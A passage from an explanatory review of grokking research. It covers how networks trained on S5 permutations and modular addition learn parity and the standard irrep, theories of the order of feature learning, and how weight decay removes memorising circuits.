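| Standard irrep | 7.55 | 7.23 |

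Both ablations indicate that the standard irrep has replaced the sign irrep as the feature that determines the answer, but that the network keeps the sign irrep and has a loss hundreds of times lower because of it.

Parity remains useful because it helps separate the correct answer from its closest competitors. Under the standard irrep, these are the ten candidates that are wrong by a single swap, which are 2 points behind. All ten have the wrong parity, so the sign irrep lowers their scores. Judging by the logit similarities, the sign irrep's weight in this network was about two-thirds that of the standard irrep, which increases the lead over these candidates from 2 points to about 3.3. The closest competitors are then the 20 candidates that are wrong by a cycle of three objects, which have the right parity and remain 3 points behind.

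The loss falls roughly exponentially as the lead grows, so raising the smallest lead from 2 to 3 can reduce the loss by orders of magnitude. Parity is a good complement to the feature that can solve the task, though it can't solve the task by itself.

### A destination computed before training

Jeong and colleagues used the multiplication table to compute where a network's embeddings should end up, and then tested whether getting there is what takes so long. Each row of an embedding is a list of 120 numbers, one per permutation. For every irrep there is a matrix that keeps the part of the list belonging to that irrep and deletes the rest. Its entry for permutations x and y is

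$$P_{x,y} = \frac{d}{120}\,\chi(xy^{-1})$$

where d is the irrep's dimension and χ its trace. For the sign irrep, the entry is +1/120 if x and y have the same parity and −1/120 if they don't, so the matrix keeps only the difference between the averages over even and odd permutations. For the standard irrep, the entries are 16/120 on the diagonal and 8/120 for permutations that differ by one swap. This matrix keeps 16 of the 120 dimensions.

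The formula uses no training data or trained weights. Jeong and colleagues also proved that the subspaces built from whole irreps are the only ones that respect the symmetry of the task. Renaming every first input a as ga and every second input b as bh changes the answer ab to gabh but leaves the task otherwise the same. Any other subspace would depend on how the elements were named.

A target subspace is one of these subspaces whose irreps together distinguish all the group's elements from one another. It must contain each of its irreps completely, because the best readout sums products of all of that irrep's matrix entries. If the embedding keeps only two of the standard irrep's four coordinates, the correct answer's score drops from 4 to 2.

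S5 has two smallest target subspaces, one for each four-dimensional irrep. Larger ones also exist, including those of the five-dimensional irreps that some of Chughtai and colleagues' networks used. The calculation therefore narrows down the possible targets, but the prediction that training will lead to one of the smallest needs testing.

### What ordinary networks did during the delay

Jeong and colleagues trained 20 networks on 40 per cent of the S5 table with no restrictions. All fitted the training set by step 400, at a median of 390 steps. Test accuracy reached 95 per cent at a median of 64,050 steps, with individual runs ranging from 27,600 to 160,500.

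To see what the networks were doing in between, the researchers split the logits in two. They fitted the ideal scores of all the irreps to the logits and called the fitted part the generalising component. They called the rest the memorising component because, early on, the answers it favoured were correct for about as large a fraction of the table as the network had memorised. They also measured alignment, which is the standard irrep's share of the embeddings and starts at about 0.133. The medians were:

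| Point in training | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Step 10,000 | The sign irrep makes up 96% of the generalising component |
| Step 45,000 | The memorising component alone gets 1.9% of all pairs right, and test accuracy is 2.5% |
| When each run generalises | Alignment is 0.545 |
| End of training | Alignment is 0.905 |

For much of the delay, then, parity made up almost all of the generalising component of the logits. The 96 per cent is a share of that component only, so it doesn't measure how much of the whole output was parity.

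By step 45,000, the memorising component had nearly stopped producing correct answers, but the networks had not yet generalised. Their test accuracy was 2.5 per cent, while parity alone could give at most 2.1 per cent on these test pairs (a little above 1/60 because the answers are not perfectly evenly spread). Some information finer than parity must therefore already have been affecting the answers.

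The standard irrep's contribution rose about sixtyfold between its low point midway through the delay and generalisation. It overtook the sign irrep only at the end of the delay, as the memorising component disappeared and test accuracy rose.

When the networks generalised, the alignment of their embeddings was only a little over halfway from its starting value to its final one. Eight of the 20 networks never exceeded an alignment of 0.58 and still got every test pair right, so high alignment isn't necessary for generalisation. Alignment may affect how quickly a network generalises, since the two networks with the lowest final alignment were also the two slowest.

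The standard irrep won in all 20 runs, regardless of which of the two four-dimensional irreps started out stronger. When Jeong and colleagues deliberately raised the initial alignment with the other irrep to 0.15, that irrep won in three of ten runs, and at 0.18 it won in all five. They say the reason for the default is unknown, but a plausible explanation is that the standard irrep needs only 25 neurons, while the other needs 100.

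### Starting in the target subspace

If the delay is the time it takes to find the target subspace, a network that starts there should have no delay. Jeong and colleagues tested this by applying the standard irrep's matrix to the embeddings and output weights at every step, which confined both to the irrep's 16-dimensional subspace. All ten networks generalised, at a median of 150 steps. They did so before fitting the training set, which took 220 steps.

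Without weight decay, the restricted networks generalised at step 200, while ordinary networks still had not after 100,000 steps, so weight decay does not explain the faster generalisation. The restriction also didn't need to continue during training, because applying the matrix once beforehand led to generalisation within 270 steps.

Other subspaces worked less well:

| Restricted to | Dimensions | Best training accuracy | Best test accuracy |
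|---|---|---|---|
| Target subspace | 16 | 100% | 100% |
| Main directions of a trained network | 16 | 100% | 96.9% |
| Half of the target subspace | 8 | 35.7% | 23.4% |
| Random subspace | 16 | 14.0% | 0.8% |

The benefit therefore comes from the particular 16 dimensions chosen, not from reducing the number of dimensions. These dimensions encode a large part of the solution, since computing them requires the full multiplication table, including the entries the network is supposed to work out. The result helps diagnose the delay, but it doesn't provide a way to train networks faster on a task whose structure is unknown.

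Jeong and colleagues also rotated the initial embeddings part of the way towards the target subspace. The closer a network started, the sooner it generalised, following the formula

$$\tau = t_0 + C\,\alpha_0^{-p}$$

Here τ is the step at which the network generalises and α₀ is the initial alignment. The fitted values are t₀ = 459, C = 99.5 and p = 3.22, so an initial alignment of 0.5 gives a τ of about 1,400 steps. Rotating towards a random 16-dimensional subspace made no difference.

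Fitted to the rotated networks alone, the formula predicted 63,158 steps for ordinary ones, within 1.4 per cent of the observed median. Some of that accuracy is luck, since the median of the first ten of the 20 ordinary runs was 76,650. The exponent also ranged from about 3.2 to 4.2 across fits and choices of training pairs, so the shape of the relation is better supported than the exact numbers.

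The length of the delay also depends on the training method. When each step used a small random batch instead of the whole training set, ordinary networks fitted the training set at step 15,200 and generalised at step 19,300, so little delay remained. The restricted networks still generalised much sooner, at step 260.

### Blocking the target subspace

The opposite experiment prevents the network from ever reaching a target subspace. Deleting only the standard irrep would not do this, because the network could solve the task with any of the other faithful irreps. Jeong and colleagues therefore removed every faithful irrep, leaving only the trivial and sign irreps. None of the ten networks generalised. Each got exactly 149 of the 8,640 test pairs right, and when the researchers also removed the sign irrep, each got exactly 75. If the answers were spread perfectly evenly, these counts would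 be 144 and 72.

The scores are identical because the researchers also restricted the output weights, which gives all 60 permutations of the same parity the same score. The software then breaks the tie the same way every time. A six-layer transformer with the same restriction also reached 149.

The accuracy ceiling also held beyond S5. In 157 configurations covering four tasks, each with irreps that could not distinguish every element, the final accuracy was on average within 3 per cent of the ceiling computed in advance. These results confirm that parity cannot lead to the full answer. They don't show that ordinary networks spend the delay searching for the target subspace. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that this claim rests on their other experiments.

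### Moving the embeddings during the delay

A more direct test changes the embeddings partway through training. Jeong and colleagues paused 20 ordinary runs at step 5,000, rotated the embeddings without changing their size, and resumed training. The speed-ups compare each run's total time to generalisation with that of the same run left alone:

| Rotation at step 5,000 | Median speed-up |
|---|---|
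| Towards the target subspace, to an alignment of 0.7 | 2.40× |
| Towards a random subspace, by the same angle | 1.10× |
| Away from the target subspace, to an alignment of 0.05 | 0.95× |

Rotating the embeddings towards the target subspace led to earlier generalisation than a random rotation in every run. Jeong and colleagues conclude that alignment is a cause of generalisation and not just a symptom of progress. They also found that increasing the power of random noise in the training updates a hundredfold changed the delay by a factor of only 1.1, which is evidence against the idea that the delay is the time it takes for a chance jump to occur.

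However, alignment seems to be only part of what determines the delay. According to the formula, a network that *starts* with an alignment of 0.7 generalises in under 800 steps, but a typical network moved to 0.7 at step 5,000 needed roughly 20,000 more. Something in the first 5,000 steps must slow the network down even when its embeddings are well aligned. One possible cause is memorisation, which leaves very little training loss to drive further change. Another is that the rest of the weights have adapted to the old embeddings.

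The rotation away from the target subspace also suggests that alignment alone does not determine the delay as steeply as the formula implies. The rotation cut alignment to less than half that of random embeddings but lengthened the time to generalisation by only about 5 per cent, far less than the formula would give.

### Does parity help, hinder or merely come first?

Networks can learn the whole permutation without first learning parity. The networks confined to the standard irrep's subspace had no sign irrep in their embeddings and generalised within a few hundred steps. Learning parity also doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the rest of the permutation. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks with small hidden layers consistently learned the sign irrep early, even when they never generalised.

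It is harder to tell whether parity prolongs the delay. A long delay can occur without it, as in A5, the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects. A5 has no sign irrep, and all of its irreps except the trivial one are faithful, so there is no cruder irrep to learn first. In Jeong and colleagues' experiments, three of five ordinary networks trained on A5 generalised within 170,000 steps, at a median of about 110,000. Networks trained on S6, the group of permutations of six objects, generalised after about 1,300 steps, even though S6 has a sign irrep. But the table for A5 has 3,600 entries and the one for S6 has more than 500,000, so the comparison can't rule out a smaller effect of parity.

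The difference groups that Howe imposed on addition networks were harmless, but this doesn't carry over to parity, because the sign and standard irreps don't share features the way differences and sums do.

In small networks, parity and finer features may compete for neurons. Some of the small networks trained by Chughtai and colleagues lost the sign irrep late in training, apparently making room for an irrep with more dimensions. These networks had already generalised, though, so this doesn't show that parity had hindered them earlier.

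None of these interventions removes the sign irrep alone. Restricting a network to the standard irrep also removes 103 other dimensions, and rotating the embeddings changes every dimension at once. A direct test would delete the sign irrep's single dimension from the embeddings and output weights, leave the other 119 unchanged, and see whether the delay changes.

For now, the evidence best fits the view that parity only comes first. Learning parity early isn't evidence that it is useful for learning the whole permutation, and Sivasankar made the same point about signals that precede grokking. Networks can learn parity with just a few neurons. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) also proved that a class of simplified networks learns irreps one at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs are encoded.

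For some other groups, the solution requires a crude feature. Q8 × C2, a group of 16 elements, has no faithful irrep, so its smallest target subspace combines a two-dimensional irrep, which fails to distinguish some elements, with a one-dimensional irrep that only divides the group into halves. The network needs both to tell all the elements apart, so neither can replace the other.

### Leftover features

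Neel Nanda, who worked on the S5 study with Chughtai, suggested on the podcast AXRP that networks might contain "vestigial organs", parts that were useful early in training and remain after a later algorithm has made them unnecessary. He did not know of a concrete example but said he would be very surprised if there were none.

The sign irrep was still lowering the loss in the main network of Chughtai and colleagues, so it isn't vestigial in Nanda's sense. It does resemble a vestigial feature in that it forms early and usually remains after the standard irrep supersedes it. Stander and colleagues found at least two parity neurons in every network they trained, including 128 for S5 and 100 for S6.

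The parity feature was also of limited use early on. It could not raise accuracy above 1/60, so it was never a working solution to the task, even before the standard irrep replaced it.

Many networks also contain neurons that are unnecessary at the end of training. Stander and colleagues removed every neuron that didn't fit their account of the final algorithm, and accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and fell to 98 and 99 per cent in the other two. Finding out whether these neurons were ever useful would require the same ablation at an earlier checkpoint.

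In the eight networks of Jeong and colleagues that generalised with low alignment, between 43 and 67 per cent of the squared size of the embeddings lay outside the standard irrep's subspace at the end of training. That part could include parity, other irreps that the network still uses, or the remains of memorised answers. Here too, the question is whether any of it is left over, which its size alone can't show.

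## Why features are learned one after another

Networks trained on S5 learn parity tens of thousands of epochs before the feature that solves the task. Three theories of much simpler networks suggest reasons for this order. In all three, a neuron grows according to how well its output matches the network's remaining error. The features that reduce the error fastest therefore grow first, and once the network has learned them, other features match the remaining error better. The theories make different assumptions about the training data and the starting weights, which limits what each can explain about grokking.

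### Inactive and active neurons

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, analysed networks with one hidden layer whose starting weights are close to zero. At first every neuron is inactive, meaning that it is too small to affect the output. Each inactive neuron develops independently of the others, and its utility determines how:

$$U(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[f_\theta(x)\cdot r(x)\big]$$

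Here θ stands for the neuron's weights and f for its contribution to the output. The residual r is the correct output minus what the active neurons already produce, and the average is over all inputs x. Utility is high when the neuron's output points in the same direction as the residual.

An inactive neuron turns towards weights with higher utility while it is still tiny. Its size s also grows, but very unevenly. If the neurons square their input, the utility U stays constant and the learning rate is 1, then

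$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 3s^2U, \qquad s(t) = \frac{s_0}{1 - t/T}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{3Us_0}$$

Halfway to time T, the neuron has only doubled in size. At 90 per cent of T it has grown tenfold, and almost all of its growth comes after that. This produces a long plateau in the loss followed by a sudden drop.

A neuron counts as active once it is large enough to affect the output. The active neurons then adjust together until the loss stops falling. This shrinks the residual, which gives the inactive neurons a new utility to increase. The two steps then repeat.

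### Three waves, learned in order of size

Kunin and colleagues tested the theory on addition modulo 20. They encoded each number a as a fixed template of 20 values rotated by a places, instead of as a one-hot vector. Given a and b, the network has to output the template rotated by a + b places. The template is the sum of three cosine waves with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and Fourier coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5.

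The highest utility a neuron can reach at a given frequency is proportional to the cube of that frequency's coefficient, because the encoding enters the calculation three times, once for each input and once for the output. Halving the coefficient therefore cuts the utility to an eighth. The loss remaining after each step is the sum of the squared coefficients not yet learned, divided by 20:

| Frequencies learned | Loss | Next frequency | Its highest utility, relative to frequency 1 |
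|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.56 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 3 | 1/8 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.31 | 5 | 1/64 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 0 | | |

For aligned neurons of the same size, the waiting times would be in the ratio 1 to 8 to 64. The actual times can differ because neurons need time to align, and inactive neurons keep any growth from earlier plateaus. Kunin and colleagues therefore simulated the two-step process from the same starting weights as a real network with 18 neurons. The simulation closely matched the network's training, including the order of the frequencies and the timing of the drops.

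In this example, the network learned frequency 5 last because it was the smallest part of the template, even though it was also the least expressive feature. Frequency 5 places the 20 numbers at only four points on the circle, while frequency 1 places each number at a different point.

Most grokking experiments use one-hot inputs, which give all frequencies equal coefficients. The theory then predicts no particular order, so the random initial weights must determine the order, as they determine the outcome when frequencies compete within a single neuron.

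### How the encoding and the irrep's dimension set the order

Marchetti and colleagues extended this theory from addition to any finite group, and from two inputs to a sequence of k elements that the network has to combine. They proved that the next irrep to be learned is the one with the highest score among those still missing:

$$\text{score}(\rho) = \frac{\lVert \hat x[\rho]\rVert^{\,k+1}}{(C_\rho\, n_\rho)^{(k-1)/2}}$$

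The numerator measures how strongly the encoding contains the irrep ρ. In the denominator, n is the irrep's dimension, and C is 1 if the irrep is equivalent to its complex conjugate and 2 otherwise. With one-hot inputs, the numerator is 1 for every irrep, so the network learns lower-dimensional irreps first. Longer sequences strengthen this preference.

Marchetti and colleagues tested the prediction on D3, the group of rotations and reflections of a triangle. D3 has the same structure as the permutations of three objects, so it also has a one-dimensional sign irrep, along with a two-dimensional irrep that tells all six elements apart. The formula gives the sign irrep a score 1.4 times the other's for sequences of two elements, 2 times for three, 2.8 times for four and 4 times for five. The networks learned the sign irrep first, and the gap before they learned the two-dimensional irrep widened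 as the sequences grew from two to five elements.

That agrees with the theory, but the gaps measured in training steps don't isolate the effect of sequence length. The researchers used larger starting weights for longer sequences and a different learning rate for sequences of length two, and both settings affect how long a neuron takes to become active.

For pairs of S5 permutations with one-hot inputs, the formula gives these scores relative to the sign irrep:

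| Irrep | Relative score |
|---|---|
| Sign | 1 |
| Four-dimensional (two irreps) | 0.50 |
| Five-dimensional (two irreps) | 0.45 |
| Six-dimensional | 0.41 |

The sign irrep's score is well ahead of the others, which are close together. This fits Chughtai and colleagues' finding that networks consistently learned the sign irrep first and the rest in no strict order. Marchetti and colleagues say that the preference for small irreps was hard to detect in earlier experiments because it is weak when k = 2. But the two four-dimensional irreps have equal scores, so the formula can't explain why networks prefer the standard one.

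A different encoding could reverse the order in which the features are learned. Since the encoding's strength is cubed when k = 2, the standard irrep would overtake the sign irrep if the encoding contained it about 26 per cent more strongly. Reversing the order would test whether learning parity first affects what follows.

The theory also has a different endpoint from the S5 networks. The theory uses squared error, and its network has to reproduce the encoded answer exactly, which requires every irrep in the encoding. The S5 networks only had to give the right answer the highest score, and most did so with two irreps and 128 hidden neurons. The construction that Marchetti and colleagues use to guarantee an exact solution would need 7,140 neurons for S5, though fewer might be enough.

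The activation function also affects when irreps are learned. Networks with ReLU learned them in an order similar to the one in the theory. With tanh and pairs of inputs, several irreps appeared closer together in time. The theory relies on a squared term to combine two inputs, and tanh has no such term near zero.

### Why the readout has to learn first

Both theories assume training on the whole table, so they have no test set and no delay between fitting and generalising. Their plateaus are in *training* loss, but in grokking the training loss is already close to zero during the delay, which leaves hardly any residual to drive learning of the next feature.

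*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025), which later appeared at a conference as *Li₂* (Tian, 2026), addresses this problem with a three-stage theory. In the lazy stage, the readout fits the training answers using nearly random hidden activations. In the independent stage, each hidden neuron learns a feature by itself. In the interactive stage, the features already learned affect what other neurons learn.

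The order of the first two stages follows from the training signal that reaches the hidden layer. Leaving out a step that centres the data, this signal is

$$G = (Y - FV)\,V^{\top}$$

where F holds the hidden activations, V the readout weights and Y the correct answers. The signal is a product of the remaining error and the readout. At the start, V is random, so G carries no useful information about the answers. As the readout learns, V comes to reflect which neurons are active for which answers, and G becomes approximately proportional to YYᵀF. Multiplying by YYᵀ replaces a neuron's activation on each example with the sum of its activations over all examples that have the same answer. The signal therefore pushes each neuron to respond similarly to examples with the same answer.

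If the readout fits the training set perfectly, the error vanishes and so does the signal that trains the hidden features. Weight decay prevents this by keeping the readout slightly too small to fit perfectly. The remaining signal is roughly proportional to the strength of the weight decay, which therefore acts as a learning rate for the hidden features.

Tian tested this on addition modulo 71, training networks with 2,048 hidden neurons on 40 per cent of the table. Around epoch 100, the signal to the hidden layer was larger with weight decay than without it, and only the networks trained with weight decay grokked. Large changes in the readout came before large changes in the hidden weights. These results are averages over 15 starting points.

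Tian's mathematics supports the claim that the readout must learn something about the answers before feature learning can begin. This is weaker than Tian's conclusion that memorisation must come first. When the readout's starting weights are small, a useful signal appears almost immediately and grows as the readout learns. Setting those weights to zero removes the initial noise, which sped up feature learning in Tian's experiments, by up to ten times in networks with several hidden layers. Tian also notes that anything that slows the fitting of the training answers can leave the signal in place for longer, so weight decay isn't strictly necessary either.

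According to the theory, moderately scaling up a network's output should speed up grokking if the starting weights are small. This prediction fits less well with earlier evidence, because Kumar and colleagues found that scaling up the output lengthened the delay.

### An energy function whose peaks are features

In the independent stage, each neuron follows the signal uphill on an energy function:

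$$E(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \tilde Y^{\top}\sigma(Xw)\rVert^2$$

Here w is the neuron's input weights, scaled to length 1; X contains the training inputs; σ is the activation function; and Ỹ is the centred table of answers. To calculate the energy, one subtracts the neuron's average activation from each of its activations, adds up the results separately for each answer, squares these sums, adds the squares and halves the total. A neuron has high energy if its activation differs strongly between answers.

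Suppose a neuron that squares its input is used for addition modulo 6, and its weights are positive for even numbers and negative for odd ones, all of the same size. The weights add up when both inputs are even or both are odd and cancel otherwise, so the neuron is active exactly when the answer is even. This gives it twice the energy of a neuron tuned to frequency 1 or 2. It has about seven times the energy of a neuron that might be used to memorise a single pair, with equal weights on one first number and one second number and zero weights elsewhere.

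Tian proved that when neurons square their input and the training data cover the whole table, every local maximum of the energy belongs to a single irrep, or to a pair of complex irreps that together form a real one. At a local maximum, no small change in the weights raises the energy. These maxima are the features that neurons learn. For irreps with real matrices, the energy at the maximum is inversely proportional to the irrep's dimension, so in S5 it is four times as high for parity as for the standard irrep.

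Before any feature has been learned, a neuron's best output weights are those that match its total activity for each answer. With those weights, the utility defined by Kunin and colleagues is proportional to the square root of this energy. A fourfold difference in energy is therefore a twofold difference in utility, as in the table of scores for S5. The theories describe different training conditions but agree about which features the error initially favours.

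### Which features a training set can support

Removing examples changes the energy function and can eliminate some of its peaks. Tian's sample-size theorem covers a random training set of n pairs from a group with M elements. With probability at least 1 − δ, the peaks for irreps of dimension d survive if

$$n \gtrsim d^2 M\log(M/\delta)$$

The symbol ≳ means "at least a constant multiple of", and the theorem doesn't give the constant. For addition, the necessary share of the table should fall as the modulus M grows, roughly in proportion to log M / M. Going from modulus 23 to 127 would reduce it by a factor of about 3.6. Tian trained networks on addition with many moduli and on combinations of several modular additions. The share at which test accuracy rose sharply from near 0 to near 1 followed this prediction.

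On S5, the formula gives a number of examples 16 times as large for the standard irrep as for parity. A training set might therefore be large enough to preserve parity, the crude feature, but too small to preserve the standard irrep, which solves the task. However, the theorem gives only a sufficient number of examples, so it doesn't prove that smaller training sets fail.

Near the boundary, peaks for general features and for memorisation can coexist, and the learning rate can determine which one a network reaches. When training on 20 per cent of the table for addition modulo 127, learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 led to Fourier features, but a rate of 0.005 led to solutions that did not generalise and had much higher energy. According to Tian, small steps keep the weights near the lower, general peak, while large steps carry them away from it.

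### From learned features to missing ones

The neurons stop developing independently once they have learned features that the readout can use. Tian proved that if the hidden layer has learned only some of the irreps, the energy function changes so that its only peaks are at the missing ones. The readout already uses the learned irreps to predict the answers, so they no longer appear in the remaining error, and another neuron with the same feature would do little to reduce it. Neurons with similar activations also push each other toward different features.

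This explains how a network could learn parity and then the standard irrep without parity being a step towards the standard irrep. Learning parity removes the part of the error that parity accounts for, and the remaining error still pushes the network towards a feature that distinguishes more permutations. However, Tian's theory doesn't cover the time between stages, so it can't predict how long the network takes to go from one feature to the next.

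### A proof for every finite group

In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues, who also did the work on competition between frequencies, published a proof that covers all finite groups. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* considers squaring neurons trained on the whole table with the loss used in most grokking experiments. It shows that from random starting weights, each neuron ends up with a single irrep, or a conjugate pair of them, with probability one.

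They also showed that training reduces the neuron's matrix of coefficients for that irrep to rank one, which means that the matrix is the product of a single column and a single row. For the standard irrep of S5, the neuron's weights could otherwise involve any four-by-four matrix. This agrees with the earlier finding by Wu and colleagues that each neuron in the standard irrep's circuit corresponds to one pair of points.

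The proof uses a simplified loss that is accurate only while the network's outputs are small, and it guarantees that training stays close to the simplified version only for a limited time. It also analyzes a procedure that trains the directions of the weights first and their overall scale afterwards. In an experiment on a group of 21 elements, the neurons developed the predicted pattern.

The proof also shows that a neuron devoted entirely to a weaker frequency is at a local maximum of the utility, whereas Kunin and colleagues had stated that the strongest frequency is the only local maximum. If the neuron adds a strong frequency with a small amplitude ε, the loss in utility is proportional to ε², while the gain is proportional only to ε³. A neuron can therefore settle on a weak frequency from the start. It still grows more slowly than a neuron on a strong frequency, so the features can still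 be learned in the predicted order.

This also explains why He and colleagues found that more neurons settled on larger irreps when they trained networks on the permutations of four objects, even though small irreps have higher peaks. Larger irreps start with larger shares of the random weights, which gives them a head start within each neuron. The feature that a network learns first therefore need not be the one that most of its neurons learn. For example, the main S5 network of Chughtai and colleagues had only a few parity neurons.

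### Whether learning a new feature removes an old one

The theories cover different parts of the problem:

| Theory | Training data | Starting weights | Fate of learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunin and colleagues | Whole table or all inputs | Close to zero | Kept in modular addition, but can disappear in other tasks |
| Marchetti and colleagues | Whole table | Close to zero | Kept |
| Tian | Whole table for the exact peaks, random part for their stability | Random, with a small readout | New ones added, but memorisation can replace them when data are scarce |
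| He and colleagues | Whole table | Random, with small outputs | One irrep kept per neuron, the others lost |

Of the four theories, only Tian's covers a split between training and test data. It is also the only one that includes weight decay, which most of the S5 and addition experiments used.

Kunin and colleagues describe a way for an active neuron to become inactive again without weight decay. It can happen in a network that predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs, where each coefficient is the product of two trainable weights. Suppose the target is the sum of two independent inputs, each with variance 1, and a third input is a copy of that sum with added noise of variance 2. The third input has the strongest relation to the target, so the network learns it first and gives it a coefficient of 0.5, which halves the average squared error. The remaining error then activates the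 other two inputs. The best solution gives each of them a coefficient of 1 and the noisy copy a coefficient of 0, so training removes the early feature.

The noisy copy disappears because it overlaps with the features that replace it, but different irreps don't overlap in this way. When Marchetti and colleagues add a new irrep to the network, the loss splits into separate parts for the old and new neurons, and the old neurons don't change. On S5, this predicts that the network keeps parity after learning the standard irrep, as Chughtai and colleagues' main network did.

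According to Tian's theory, a network could lose a general feature when training data are scarce. Memorising solutions can then have higher energy than general ones, and with enough further training the weights may move towards the memorising solutions. On S5 the opposite happens, and more general features replace less general ones.

None of these theories explains why some smaller S5 networks lost the sign irrep late in training. The proofs about irreps assume either enough neurons for every feature or neurons that develop independently, so they don't cover competition between features for a limited number of neurons. They also don't cover how weight decay affects a feature after another one has made it mostly redundant.

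## How weight decay removes early components

Weight decay shrinks every weight at every step, so a component survives only if the gradient of the training loss keeps restoring its weights. A component that doesn't affect the training loss therefore fades away. The removal of the memorising circuit needs a further explanation, because that circuit produces the correct training answers during the delay.

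### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed that the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one, meaning that it produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm. Once a network gets every training example right, it can lower its loss further by scaling up its logits, which makes its answers more confident. Larger logits need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. If the generalising circuit is more efficient, training can reduce the sum of loss and penalty by strengthening it and letting the memorising circuit shrink, even though both give the right training answers.

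As an invented example, suppose the logit a circuit gives the right answer equals its efficiency times its squared weight norm. The generalising circuit has an efficiency of 2, the memorising circuit has 1, and the network needs a total logit of 10. The generalising circuit alone would need a squared norm of 5, and the memorising circuit alone would need 10. If each supplied half the logit, the total would be 7.5. Each unit of logit that moves to the generalising circuit reduces the total squared norm by half a unit, so the weight decay penalty is lowest when the memorising circuit has shrunk to zero.

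Whether weight decay removes a component completely depends on how logits grow with the weights, as well as on efficiency. In a ReLU network with κ layers of weights and no biases, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the logits by c to the power κ, so with two layers the logits grow by c squared. Varma and colleagues proved that, for circuits with identical logits on the training set, the total is lowest when the less efficient circuit has exactly zero weight, provided κ is at least 2. If κ is smaller, the less efficient circuit keeps some weight. With κ = 1 in the example, the total needed to reach 10 is lowest when 8 comes from the generalising circuit and 2 from the memorising one.

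The theorem gives the lowest total, but training may not reach it. With more than two layers, the first small amount of logit from a new circuit adds the most weight-decay penalty per unit, so a network could keep memorising even when generalising would have a lower penalty.

For the delay to occur, the generalising circuit must be slower to learn as well as more efficient. Varma and colleagues showed this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, a general one that was correct on all inputs and a memorising one that was correct only on training inputs. Training could change only how strongly each table contributed. When the general table was more efficient but started to grow more slowly, the simulation reproduced grokking. When both grew at the same speed, training and test loss fell together, and when the general table was less efficient, test loss never fell. The simulation used κ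 = 1.2, for which the theorem leaves the memorising table with an eighth of the general table's weight. The general circuit's slowness was built into the simulation, whereas the theories of feature order are attempts to explain it.

### Critical dataset size

A lookup table has to store each new training example, but a circuit that adds correctly doesn't have to change as the training set grows. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that memorisation becomes less efficient with more data, while the efficiency of generalisation stays the same. The critical dataset size is the size at which the two are equally efficient.

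They tested this with transformers trained on addition modulo 113. To isolate memorisation, they trained networks on random answers. To isolate generalisation, they used large training sets and kept only networks whose logits consisted almost entirely of Fourier waves. To produce the same logits, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the training set grew, but the generalising networks did not. Efficiency varied widely with the starting weights, and some memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising ones.

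If the theory is right, weight decay should remove the generalising circuit when there are too few examples. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole table of 12,769 pairs until they answered everything correctly, then continued training on subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell almost to zero while training accuracy stayed perfect, which they call ungrokking. The networks saw no new examples in the second stage, so interference from new data can't explain the drop. The subset size at which accuracy collapsed barely depended on the strength of weight decay. The theory predicts this, because stronger weight decay doesn't change which circuit can produce the same outputs with smaller weights. Weight decay therefore favours general solutions only when the training set is large enough.

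Near the critical size, training can also end with both circuits contributing to the network's output, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and at least six clearly settled at partial test accuracy, one of them at 83 per cent. Others paused at partial accuracy before improving further. One, trained on 1,532 pairs, stayed at about 55 per cent for ten million epochs, then rose to 100 per cent as its weight norm suddenly dropped.

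Varma and colleagues suspect that a more efficient general circuit replaced a less efficient one in that run. If so, weight decay can replace one general circuit with another, as well as replacing memorisation. But they didn't identify the circuits, and a change in the balance between memorisation and a single general circuit could produce a similar accuracy curve.

The critical size also depends on a network's history. A network trained from scratch reached about 70 per cent test accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, while networks that had already generalised kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification.

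### A few neurons take over

In sparse parity, the change of control is visible in individual neurons. Merrill and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons from five random starting points. They used the hinge loss, which is zero for any example whose score is at least 1 on the correct side. Once every training example meets that condition, the loss gradient is zero, so only weight decay changes the weights until some example's score drops below 1 again.

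At each checkpoint, the researchers removed neurons from smallest to largest to find the smallest group that still reproduced all of the network's predictions. This group shrank by orders of magnitude as test accuracy rose, ending with six neurons in three runs and eight in the other two. Eight neurons are enough for a simple solution with one neuron for each combination of the three relevant bits, and Merrill and colleagues also constructed a solution with six. A four-neuron solution exists, but none of their networks reached it. Weight decay penalises the size of weights, so it doesn't necessarily minimise the number of neurons.

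The researchers then followed the final six or eight neurons back through training. On average, these neurons were about as large as the others until shortly before test accuracy rose. They then grew rapidly while most of the rest decayed. This difference partly reflects how the neurons were selected, since neurons chosen for being large at the end must have outgrown the others at some point.

The ablation is stronger evidence. At each checkpoint, Merrill and colleagues kept only the final group of neurons and compared its test predictions with those of the whole network. The two sets of predictions came to agree fully at the transition, while the predictions of all the other neurons together agreed less and less with the whole network's. So the network did shift from relying on many neurons to relying on a few. The researchers think the growth of those few neurons caused the shift, but testing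 that would require limiting that growth during training. Results were similar with weaker weight decay and with a four-bit version of the task.

Such concentration can occur before the network has generalised. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, networks learning addition modulo 31 reached 95 per cent test accuracy between epochs 1,250 and 1,500. By then, a measure of how evenly the neurons shared the computation, with 1 meaning perfectly evenly, had already fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67. A fully trained network with the same kind of circuit scored 0.57.

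### Counting features at the transition

Counting neurons is a poor way to count features when several features share neurons. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, instead used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's hidden activations from a large set of candidate features. A penalty on the total activity of these features keeps most of them at zero for any given input.

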